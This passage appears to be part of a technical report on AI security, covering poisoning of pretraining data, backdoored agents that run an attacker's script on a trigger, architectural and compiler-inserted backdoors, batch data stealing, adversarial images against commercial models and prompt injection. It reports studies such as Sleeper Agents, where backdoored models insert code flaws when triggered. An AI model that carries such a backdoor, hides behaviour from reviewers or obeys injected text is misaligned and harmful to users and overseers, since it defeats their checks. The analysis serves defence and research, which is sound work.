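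A simpler explanation is that almost no clean document contains an unusual trigger, so even a large amount of clean training does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any remaining dilution. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should be less constant for a planted opinion about a familiar subject, because that subject also appears often in clean text.

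Training runs by Graf and colleagues, who also made the estimates for web comments, provide a check. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data that favoured one company over a rival, without using a trigger. The rivals were two car makers, two aircraft makers or two vaccine makers. For each pair, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

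Graf and colleagues set the poison as a share of tokens. Since each model read about 40 tokens per weight, their shares can also be converted into amounts:

| Model size (weights) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
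| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The two rows in each pair have similar amounts of poison, but the poison's share of the training data differs by a factor of ten. The effect is about the same in two of the pairs, and in the middle pair the larger model resisted better. The amount of poison therefore predicts the effect better than its share does, even for a familiar subject. The comparison is rough and uses small models, and the last pair is less informative because the effect levels off at around 20 points. But the comparison independently supports counting documents or tokens when estimating how much poison an attacker needs.

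### What later training did in earlier tests

All of these numbers describe models straight after the poisoned training. Post-training comes next, and it might remove the backdoor by accident.

The best-known evidence that later training might not remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned a model from the company's Claude family to have backdoors, such as inserting security flaws into code when a trigger appeared. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But Hubinger's team had full control of the fine-tuning that put the backdoors in. An attacker who scatters documents through a web collection has much less control, and the model goes through more training afterwards.

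A 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and co-authors came closer to that situation. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. Souly and colleagues report that a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish lasted through two stages of post-training, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

The 2025 team ran small tests on the language-switching backdoor, using further training on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. These results overstate how well the defence would work in practice, because the examples targeted the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a real developer wouldn't know what that behaviour was.

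Clean training without such a target was slower. In Pythia, the success rate declined gradually over at least 1,700 further gradient steps, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, 100,000 clean examples eventually brought the rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. Later papers sometimes misreport this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites Souly and colleagues' 2025 paper as showing that backdoors survive two stages of post-training.

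### An agent backdoor that survived

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They built agents (models that act through tools) that turn a user's request into terminal commands. The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change that script at any time, so they could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

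The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each from FineWeb, a public web collection. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages. The first used about 144,000 worked examples, the second used 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used trial and error on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

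One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the model's release.

The researchers sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test requests and counted a request as a success if at least one response contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a reasonable measure of the attacker's prospects, but it gives much higher figures than the chance of harm in a single encounter. The table shows both, with the lowest and highest results from three random seeds in brackets.

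| Trigger and counting rule, after all three clean stages | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path, at least one hit in 32 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) |
| Company name in a path, single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Inserted string, at least one hit in 32 | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |
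| Inserted string, single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The single-attempt rates also show that hits are unevenly spread across requests. If every request with the inserted string had a 1.8% chance per attempt, about 44% of requests (1 − 0.982³²) would produce at least one hit in 32 tries. The measured figure was 10.5%, so a few requests apparently set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never did.

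Post-training made the backdoor trigger more often. Immediately after pretraining, the largest model issued the command for 30.2% of requests containing the company name, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0% across three seeds. The figure rose to 92.0% after the model was trained on worked examples, and the last two stages of post-training barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a model that has only been pretrained hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A supplier that tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that customers would activate by training the model for their own purposes.

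The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents expressed the rule. One version used imitation conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command, and the other used ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as a fact about how some system works. The conversations left a success rate of 3.2% in the largest model with the company name, and none with the inserted string. All the figures in the table come from the prose version, which is also harder to filter out of training data because technical prose is much harder to spot than imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief, which later training on conversations doesn't correct.

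The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. They never issued the command in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests, and clean agents never issued it at all.

The comparison between the triggers is less solid than the controls make it look, because the two were tested on different kinds of requests. The requests with the company name were about setting up systems, and the published example asks for a remote setup script, so a command that downloads and runs a script more or less fits the request. For the inserted string, the researchers had removed every request about downloading or installing. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% could come from this difference. The controls also don't include setup requests with some other name in the path, so it is unclear how much the company's name contributes. "Success" means that the command appeared in the agent's output,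 and a sandbox or a request for human approval might still have stopped it.

Lower doses worked much less well. Hu and colleagues tested them on the largest model with the inserted string, using one seed per dose. The success rate was 20.0% at a dose of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Without the trigger the rate was zero, so some of the backdoor had probably survived. But a rate of 1.4% means that only 14 requests in a thousand produced at least one hit in 32 attempts, and a dose twenty times as large did worse. We can't tell from these runs how the effect depends on the dose.

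These runs also don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. In other single-seed runs, the team gave the two smaller models datasets in proportion to their size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the inserted string, success after all stages was 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one, compared with 0.8% for the largest. If only the number mattered, these rates should be roughly equal or rise with model size, whereas if only the share mattered, the smallest model should have the highest rate because its dataset was the smallest. The middle model's 20.8% is also higher than its rate in any of its three main runs, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset. Random variation between runs seems to outweigh everything else at this level.

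With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs. This is consistent with the 2025 result, because the planted behaviour is more complicated and had to last through three further stages. The documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. Still, nobody should quote 250 as the number needed to backdoor an agent. The dose that worked reliably, 500,000 documents, would be hard to deliver through web comments. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages.

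### A planted preference that faded

By contrast, one stage of clean post-training, on examples of chat and safe answers, removed most of the preference planted in Graf and colleagues' small models at a 0.1% dose. Pretraining had raised the smallest model's preference for the attacker's company by 18.6 points, and 7.4 of those points, or about 40%, remained after post-training. In the model with 709 million weights, 0.9 of 20.7 points remained, and in the largest, 2.6 of 19.0, both under 15%.

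At lower doses, the larger models kept a slightly larger share of the rise. At 0.001%, the largest model retained 2.3 of 11.2 points, about a fifth. Differences this small call for some caution, because each pair of companies had only 20 test questions and one changed answer in 60 is worth 1.7 points. The decline with size is clearer than any single figure, and it also appeared when the researchers planted the text in less conspicuous formats. When the text had no labels marking question and answer, the largest model's rise of 18.2 points disappeared completely.

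### Why larger models kept one and lost the other

After post-training, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in one study and less vulnerable in the other. Both experiments used a 0.1% dose of poisoned data but differed in nearly every other respect.

| | Agent backdoor | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Issues the attacker's command when a trigger appears | Favours one company over its rival, with no trigger |
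| Form of the poison | Prose that states a rule as fact | Short questions with answers |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per weight |
| Later training | Worked examples, preference pairs, trial and error | Worked examples only |
| Measure | Command appears in at least one of 32 responses | Which of two sentences the model finds more probable |

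Allowing 32 attempts inflates the agent results but doesn't fully explain them, because the single-attempt rate for the company name still rises from 0.7% to 50.9% with size. The amount of later training doesn't explain them either, since the agents went through more of it and kept more of the poisoned behavior.

The form of the poison looks more important. The planted preferences were all written as questions and answers, much like the imitation conversations that had little lasting effect on the agents. Both studies are therefore consistent with the idea that the effect of examples of a behaviour wears off in post-training, while the effect of stated facts lasts. That can't be the whole explanation, since the weak effect of the imitation conversations also grew with the agent's size, from nothing in the smallest to 3.2% in the largest.

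A trigger may also help a planted behaviour survive later training. Training on ordinary chat affects how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about car makers, but a planted command triggered by an unusual path can go unused during that training. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it, and it fits poorly with the earlier report that a triggered backdoor for harmful answers mostly disappeared. However, safety training directly discourages harmful answers, while nothing in the agents' training discouraged downloading a script.

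The two measures also have different baselines. Graf and colleagues could measure the whole preference after pretraining and then calculate how much was left after later training. The agent backdoor couldn't be fully measured after pretraining because the model couldn't yet act as an agent, so the fraction that survived can't be calculated.

At similar model sizes, the results are closer than the headline findings suggest. At around 0.6 or 0.7 billion weights, the preference had almost gone and the agent backdoor worked in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. The striking agent results come from the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, both larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained. But larger models lost more of the preference and less of the backdoor, and nobody has explained why. The amount of training data may partly explain this. The smallest agent was trained on 167 tokens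 per weight and the largest on 25, so the small ones had far more clean training relative to their size. Planting both behaviours in the same models would separate some of these explanations, but no one has published such an experiment.

Results also varied widely between random seeds, for unclear reasons. With the same data recipe and the same post-training, the middle-sized agent's success rate with the company name was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. A developer who trains a model only once could get a result anywhere in that range. Commercial developers also use much more post-training than either study did. Many add a stage between pretraining and post-training that focuses on high-quality data, and the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they are extrapolating from three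 model sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights.

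## Backdoors built into a model's structure

An architectural backdoor consists of extra operations in a model's computational graph. Retraining the model from scratch on clean data removes any backdoor in the old weights, but it leaves these operations in place because it changes only the weights. To plant an architectural backdoor, an attacker has to alter the model's code, its saved file or the tools that produce them. This takes more access than posting text on the web, but it doesn't require poisoning any data.

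### How the extra branch works

Suppose the bank's fraud screener gives each payment a score, and any score above zero means "fraud". The attacker adds a second route through the graph:

- **Normal path:** payment → layers with learned weights → score
- **Hidden path:** payment → gate → fixed value, added to the score

The gate is a small calculation that gives 1 if the payment contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The whole model then computes:

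output = normal path + gate(input) × hidden path

Suppose the normal path scores a theft at 4 and the hidden path has the value −100. Without the trigger, the output is 4 + 0 × (−100) = 4, and the bank stops the payment. With the trigger, it is 4 + 1 × (−100) = −96, and the payment goes through. The attacker only needs to pick a value big enough to outweigh any score the normal path might give, which doesn't require knowing the weights.

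Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The gate and the hidden path contain no learned weights, so training leaves them unchanged. The gate also outputs 0 for every ordinary payment, so the normal path learns exactly what it would have learned without the branch.

Training might still learn to cancel the branch if the gate sometimes opened by accident. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built the first backdoors of this kind and saw this happen with some of their designs. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, found a way around it, which amounts to setting the hidden path to minus the normal path. The formula becomes:

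output = normal path × (1 − gate(input))

When the gate is open, the usual output is multiplied by (1 − 1), so it is zero whatever the weights are. Changing a weight then has no effect on the output, so the model learns nothing from training examples that contain the trigger.

### Evidence that the branch survives retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared three backdoored image classifiers. They planted one backdoor through the training data, using the BadNets method, and another by editing the weights directly. The third was a gate, built into the model's structure, that detected a small checkerboard in the corner of the picture. They then reset all the weights and trained each classifier on a new task, recognising 12 celebrities, and repeated this 50 times. The first two backdoors disappeared, but the third still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing, whenever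 the checkerboard was present.

In this early design, the gate let a little signal through on ordinary pictures. This reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, to 80.2%, compared with 81.4% for a clean model. The attacker could make the model answer wrongly but could not choose which answer it gave.

Langford and colleagues removed both limits by building gates out of simple logic operations, which can recognise any pattern and give exactly 0 or 1. They tried twelve variants on CIFAR-10, six that forced a chosen category and six that only degraded the answer. All twelve had a 100% attack success rate and no effect on clean accuracy. When they trained a clean and a backdoored model from the same random seed, the weights were identical to the last bit, so nobody could find such a backdoor by examining the weights alone.

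*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by three researchers at the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), gives more specific figures, which it attributes to an experiment by Langford's team. After a full reset and retraining on ImageNet, a large image collection, an architectural backdoor kept a 96.2% attack success rate, while a data-planted one fell below 2%. These figures don't match the 2024 preprint, whose experiments are mainly on CIFAR-10 and whose success rates are 100%. They may come from the version that Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, but for now they are best treated as unconfirmed. The general claim doesn't depend on them, since the celebrity experiment shows the same contrast and the algebra explains it.

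### Where an attacker can add it

The simplest place to hide a backdoor is the code that defines the model. Developers often copy this code from a public repository and train the model on their own data, which feels safe because they control the training. Langford and colleagues point out that several circulating versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, differ slightly from the original, so a few extra lines may not look odd. Their backdoors took a median of nine lines of code. Most slowed the model by 4% to 8%, but one made it more than a hundred times slower, a change someone would surely notice.

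An attacker can also add the branch to a model that has already been trained. In a test on a ResNet18 that was 92.96% accurate, loading the trained weights into a structure with an exact gate did not reduce accuracy. Poorly made gates lowered it by up to 2.2 percentage points.

Some developers design a model's structure with automated architecture search, in which a program tries many arrangements of layers and keeps those that score well. An attacker who can change the scoring rule could make it favour arrangements with a hidden weakness, and one who can add to the set of building blocks could supply a malicious block. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried changing the scoring rule. The search found structures that performed slightly worse when a trigger was present, but the difference was too small to change many answers, and ordinary training removed it within a few passes through the data.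 Childress and colleagues describe a more successful later attempt by Ren Pang and co-authors, in which the search selected structures with a shortcut that a particular trigger pattern activates. Search is still the least direct of these routes, since anyone able to rewrite the scoring rule could probably edit the resulting design too.

An attacker's last opportunity to insert a backdoor comes after training, when a compiler or export tool translates the model into a form that production machines can run. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, to add a branch to the models it compiled. The compiled model gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. The training data, source code and trained model were all clean, so reviewing them would not have revealed the backdoor.

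Clifford and colleagues also argue that a defender couldn't find the trigger by trying inputs, even if they knew its general style. This is plainly right for their image trigger, which is as hard to guess as the results of 300 coin tosses. Their text trigger is as hard to guess as 22 tosses, which have about 4.2 million possible results. It never occurs by chance in Wikipedia, but a defender who knew the style could probably try all the possibilities on a small model.

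They suggest three ways such a compiler could reach a victim. The user might download a model that someone else has compiled, install a compiler without checking its source, or use an honest compiler to which the attacker has contributed a malicious component, such as support for a new chip.

HiddenLayer, a security company, demonstrated a related attack called ShadowLogic, which adds a trigger-activated branch to a model's graph after training. According to Childress and colleagues, the branch kept working after full retraining on ImageNet. They add that a source code review can miss such a branch, which may show up only when someone compares the graph before and after export.

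The point of insertion determines where to look and what to replace:

| Where the attacker adds the branch | Where a reviewer could find it | What gets rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | The source code and every file built from it | Correcting the code and rebuilding the model |
| Architecture search | The chosen design, where it may look like any other odd connection | A new search with trusted scoring and building blocks, then training |
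| Compiler or export tool | The compiled or exported file only | Rebuilding with a trusted tool |
| A saved model file, edited after training | The graph in that file | Exporting again from a trusted copy |

### Reading or changing another user's request

In all these attacks, the trigger changes the model's response to the input that contains it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious structure can also affect other users. Servers usually run several users' requests through a model together, as a batch, to make better use of the hardware. Each request has its own position in the batch, and the model should keep the positions separate. Küchler and colleagues added operations that copy data from one position to another when a trigger appears in the attacker's request.

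The backdoor has three versions. The first replaces another user's answer with text the attacker controls, and the second gives the attacker a copy of that user's answer. Both work every time the trigger fires because they only move data. The third shifts the model's internal calculations for the other user in a chosen direction, which can make the model refuse a request or repeat the user's question in its answer. This version exposes the question as well as the answer.

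Nudging isn't certain to work, so the researchers measured how often it did on three open language models with 2 to 8 billion weights. When the goal was to make the model repeat the question, they counted a success whenever the user's prompt appeared in the output. One version of this attack succeeded 88% to 100% of the time using the best layer for each model, compared with 5% to 8% for the untouched models. Other layers did much worse, in one case 7%, but an attacker can test them all in advance and keep the best. When the gowas a refusal, the researchers checked only whether the output contained the word "sorry", which is a fairly loose standard.

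The attacker doesn't decide who shares a batch, so targeting a particular victim would be difficult. It would be easier to steal from whoever is in the batch or steer them towards a phishing site. Küchler and colleagues think such a model would most likely come from a third party that converts models to another format or hosts altered copies, since code review at a large laboratory would make the change harder to insert unnoticed.

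### A check that gives a proof

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, that can prove a graph keeps users' data separate. It gives each user's input a numbered label and tracks the labels through every operation, recording whose data could have influenced each value. Each user's final answer should carry only that user's label.

Keeping a full list of labels for every value would take too much memory, so the program records only the smallest and the largest. A value that depends on user 3 alone has the pair (3, 3), and one that depends on user 7 alone has (7, 7). Combining them gives (3, 7), the smaller of the two minimums and the larger of the two maximums. If the numbers in a pair differ, at least two users' data have mixed. Later operations can lower the first number or raise the second but can never make them equal again, so the mixing stays detectable.

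If every answer has the right single label, no user's input can affect another user's answer through the graph. This holds for all inputs, including unknown triggers. A failed check is weaker evidence, because the program tracks possible influence and may flag a connection that no attacker could exploit.

The guarantee holds only if the server assembles the batches correctly, any data stored between requests stays separate, and the compiler translates the graph faithfully. A malicious compiler like ImpNet could add a leak after the check. The guarantee doesn't cover indirect signals such as response times. Each proof applies to only one set of input sizes. An operator has to check every size it uses, because an attacker could build a branch that works only at a size that wasn't checked.

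More importantly, the checker detects only data crossing between users, so it misses other backdoors. For example, a model passes if a fraudster's trigger affects only the fraudster's own payment.

The team ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, all in a common format called ONNX. It proved 361 files, about a fifth, safe for batching and found leaks in 269. The leaks came from an ordinary compression step, not an attack. The other 1,050 files got neither result. The process needs fixed array sizes, a recognisable batch and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many real models evidently fail one of these requirements. Computing time is not the obstacle, since even the most complex models took under 30 minutes.

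### Finding and removing a hidden branch

People are poor at spotting these branches by eye, as far as anyone has tested it. Langford and colleagues gave 11 people from a university computer science department, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students, two minutes with each model's code and told them it might contain a backdoor. In 30 reviews of backdoored models, the participants found the backdoor 11 times, or 37%, and half of the correct identifications were made with little confidence. (The paper lists the total as 10, but its rows add up to 11, which gives 37%.) They also suspected something innocent in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models.

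Childress and colleagues incorrectly report this as 37% of "professional reviewers" noticing the change. The figure is a share of reviews, and most of the reviewers were students. Langford and colleagues call the study anecdotal. A security team given a day might do much better, though it would also face larger and messier models.

A reviewer using static inspection, which examines the graph without running the model, can ignore most of the network. A gate has to read something whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights. In most models, that means the raw input, the final output or a layer whose weights never change, so the reviewer can trace where those values go. Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any structure that connects the input directly to the output. That rule would have caught their own backdoor, but Langford's team later built one that reads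 only the model's output scores, and participants found it in only one of eight reviews.

Listing forbidden patterns is less promising. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build a single type of logic gate from four common operations, and thousands more that nearly work. Models without backdoors can also look suspicious. They write that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks "a lot like a backdoor".

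The largest scan of public models so far used Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, to examine 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. Childress and colleagues report in their survey that it raised 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. That total covers everything Guardian considers unsafe or suspicious, such as unsafe file formats, so it is not a count of architectural backdoors. Guardian did flag some models for backdoor-like structures, including a public file for a simulated football game. But no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger a flagged branch, so on this evidence none of these models counts as a working attack. Childress and colleagues give this caveat in one passage but later call the same findings "confirmed examples".

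Comparing the graph with an approved design is more reliable than looking for suspicious shapes, because the reviewer only has to explain the differences. It is also the natural defence against ShadowLogic and similar changes made during export. The reviewer has to compare the final file, after the compiler has merged and rearranged operations, and these legitimate changes can produce many differences to explain. The comparison will also miss a backdoor that an attacker added to the architecture code before the design was approved, because both graphs will contain it.

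Another approach leaves the branch in place but makes it hard to trigger. Langford and colleagues put a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer distorts the input so that the attacker's pattern no longer matches what the gate is built to detect. In their tests this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy, though they describe the protection as partial. It might be a useful stopgap for an operator who can't replace a model immediately.

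Rebuilding from trusted code removes the branch wherever the attacker added it, if the code, the compiler and the other tools really are trustworthy. It may take less work than the retraining that a poisoned model needs. With an exact gate, the weights are the same as those of a clean model, so the bank could load them into a clean copy of the structure, unless it suspects that the attacker changed the weights too. Childress and colleagues say that Bober-Irizar's team cut attack success from 100% to 2% by removing the branch, but the 2022 paper describes no such experiment. Deleting the branch should work in principle if it is the only one, but it is harder to establish that there isn't a second.

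The tools are difficult to trust because a compiler can insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Checking the compiler's own source isn't enough, because another compiler had to build it. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a user needs provenance for the data, the architecture, the compiler and the hardware. A digital signature can help establish provenance by showing who issued a file, but a supplier with a compromised compiler would sign the backdoored model like any other.

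## Weaknesses in standard model designs

A model that honest people build from clean data with trustworthy tools still has weaknesses. Small changes to an input can reverse its answer. A language model processes instructions and data in the same way. The server running the model usually handles requests from multiple customers, and the scores the model returns can reveal details of its internals. These weaknesses come from designs that nearly everyone uses, so comparing the model with an approved copy won't reveal them.

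### Small changes to an input

Suppose a model scores a picture by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing one input by ε moves the score by ε times the size of its weight. If the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, all the shifts point the same way:

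largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. If the average weight has a size of 0.01, the sizes add up to about 1,505. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 changes each value by one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Nobody can see that change, but it can move the score by 1,505 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, that is enough to raise an answer's probability from 5% to 95%.

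Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because most of the shifts cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015. A model can therefore work on grainy photos and still fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has altered to make the model wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such examples in 2013, and Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave the linear explanation a year later. Deep networks are nearly linear only over very small changes, so the attacker takes several small steps, each time calculating how strongly the score responds to each input value and using those responses in place of the weights.

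The calculation requires the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can use open models to make the altered picture, then send it to a closed model, which often makes the same mistake. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested this on current commercial models that describe images. The study altered 100 pictures by up to 16/255 per pixel value so that open models would confuse each one with an unrelated target picture, and counted a success when a judging model decided that the commercial model's description matched the target. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

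Those rates depend on scoring by GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under attack. When the researchers required the description to match all of the target's human-chosen keywords, the rates fell to 20%, 16% and 48%. With changes of only 4/255, the attack was weak against both GPT models. Asking a model to reason about the picture doesn't seem to help much. OpenAI's o3 detected odd artefacts in some of the altered pictures, but its final answers still described the target.

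Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success rates of up to 93% against slightly older models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) without querying the target while building the picture. A provider therefore can't rely on spotting suspicious queries beforehand.

The bank would be exposed to this weakness if it used a model to read scanned invoices or identity documents. Its payment screener reads text, so an attacker can't change a word by 1/255, as they could a pixel value, but they can search for a harmless-looking reference line that changes the screener's decision.

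### Training on attacked inputs

The main remedy is *adversarial training*. At each step, the developer searches for the small change to an example that would increase the model's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed example. In symbols, training normally minimises the average of error(x), and adversarial training minimises the average of

max error(x + δ), over all changes δ of at most ε per value

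*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four strong image classifiers trained this way. The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. An ordinary classifier gets almost nothing right under such attacks. The last column, calculated from the other two, covers only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack.

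| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |

Adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures, but researchers rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the loss for 186 models on a public leaderboard. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. They were 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any architecture, but part of that gap comes from the better architecture, so 8.5 is the fairer estimate of the loss from adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the gap was 14.0 points where Bunzel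 could match the architecture exactly. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss some recent progress.

The method also needs a lot of computation, because each search for a harmful change takes several extra passes through the network. *Generalist++* (2025) gives this as the reason few people have applied it to large datasets, and its own ImageNet runs used three search steps instead of ten.

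How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used in training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this on language models that classify spam, a task much closer to the bank's. After training against a strong automated search for misleading text, the attack succeeded against each of the 16 models at most 10% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary messages changed by no more than two percentage points. When the training used random text instead, no model reached that level of resistance, and the strong search still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time. A supplier's statement that its model has had adversarial training is therefore incomplete without the name of the attack used.

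Even a robust model can make mistakes that no person would. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to split it from another, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers could match a person's choice. It is more informative that 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately awkward, but these results show that stability against tiny changes doesn't by itself give a model human-like judgement.

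Random smoothing comes closer to a proof. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers over many tries. If one answer wins often enough, no sufficiently small change to the input can overturn it. In Jeremy Cohen and colleagues' 2019 version, the guarantee covers changes smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning answer's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations.

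With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the guarantee covers changes up to a distance of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 picture by 1/255, a step too small to see, gives a distance of √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.52, which is outside the guarantee. The proof is valid but covers less than it appears to, and the operator has to run the model many times for each picture.

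Using more computing power on each answer may also help, but mainly in models that have already had some adversarial training, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025).

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Each layer has many units called attention heads, which score every earlier token against the current one. Each head converts its scores into shares that add up to 100% and draws information from each token in proportion to its share. The calculation has no term for who wrote a token. Developers insert markers to show which text came from the user and which from a web page, but those markers are tokens too, and the model learns only from examples how much weight to give them.

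In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that writing style outweighed role markers when a model assigned roles to text. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal values which role it has assigned to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text inside different markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. In a test conversation, the probes gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being that reasoning. The probability was 83% without any markers and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's.

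This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but another experiment suggests a causal link. Removing the injected text's imitation of the model's style, while keeping its argument, cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

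The NIST taxonomy's comparison with SQL injection is right about the cause of prompt injection. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests the wrong fix. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database can't run the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation because it only predicts the next token. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a security team expecting a complete fix will rely too heavily on the model. He advises putting the main limits outside the model, on the actions its output can trigger.

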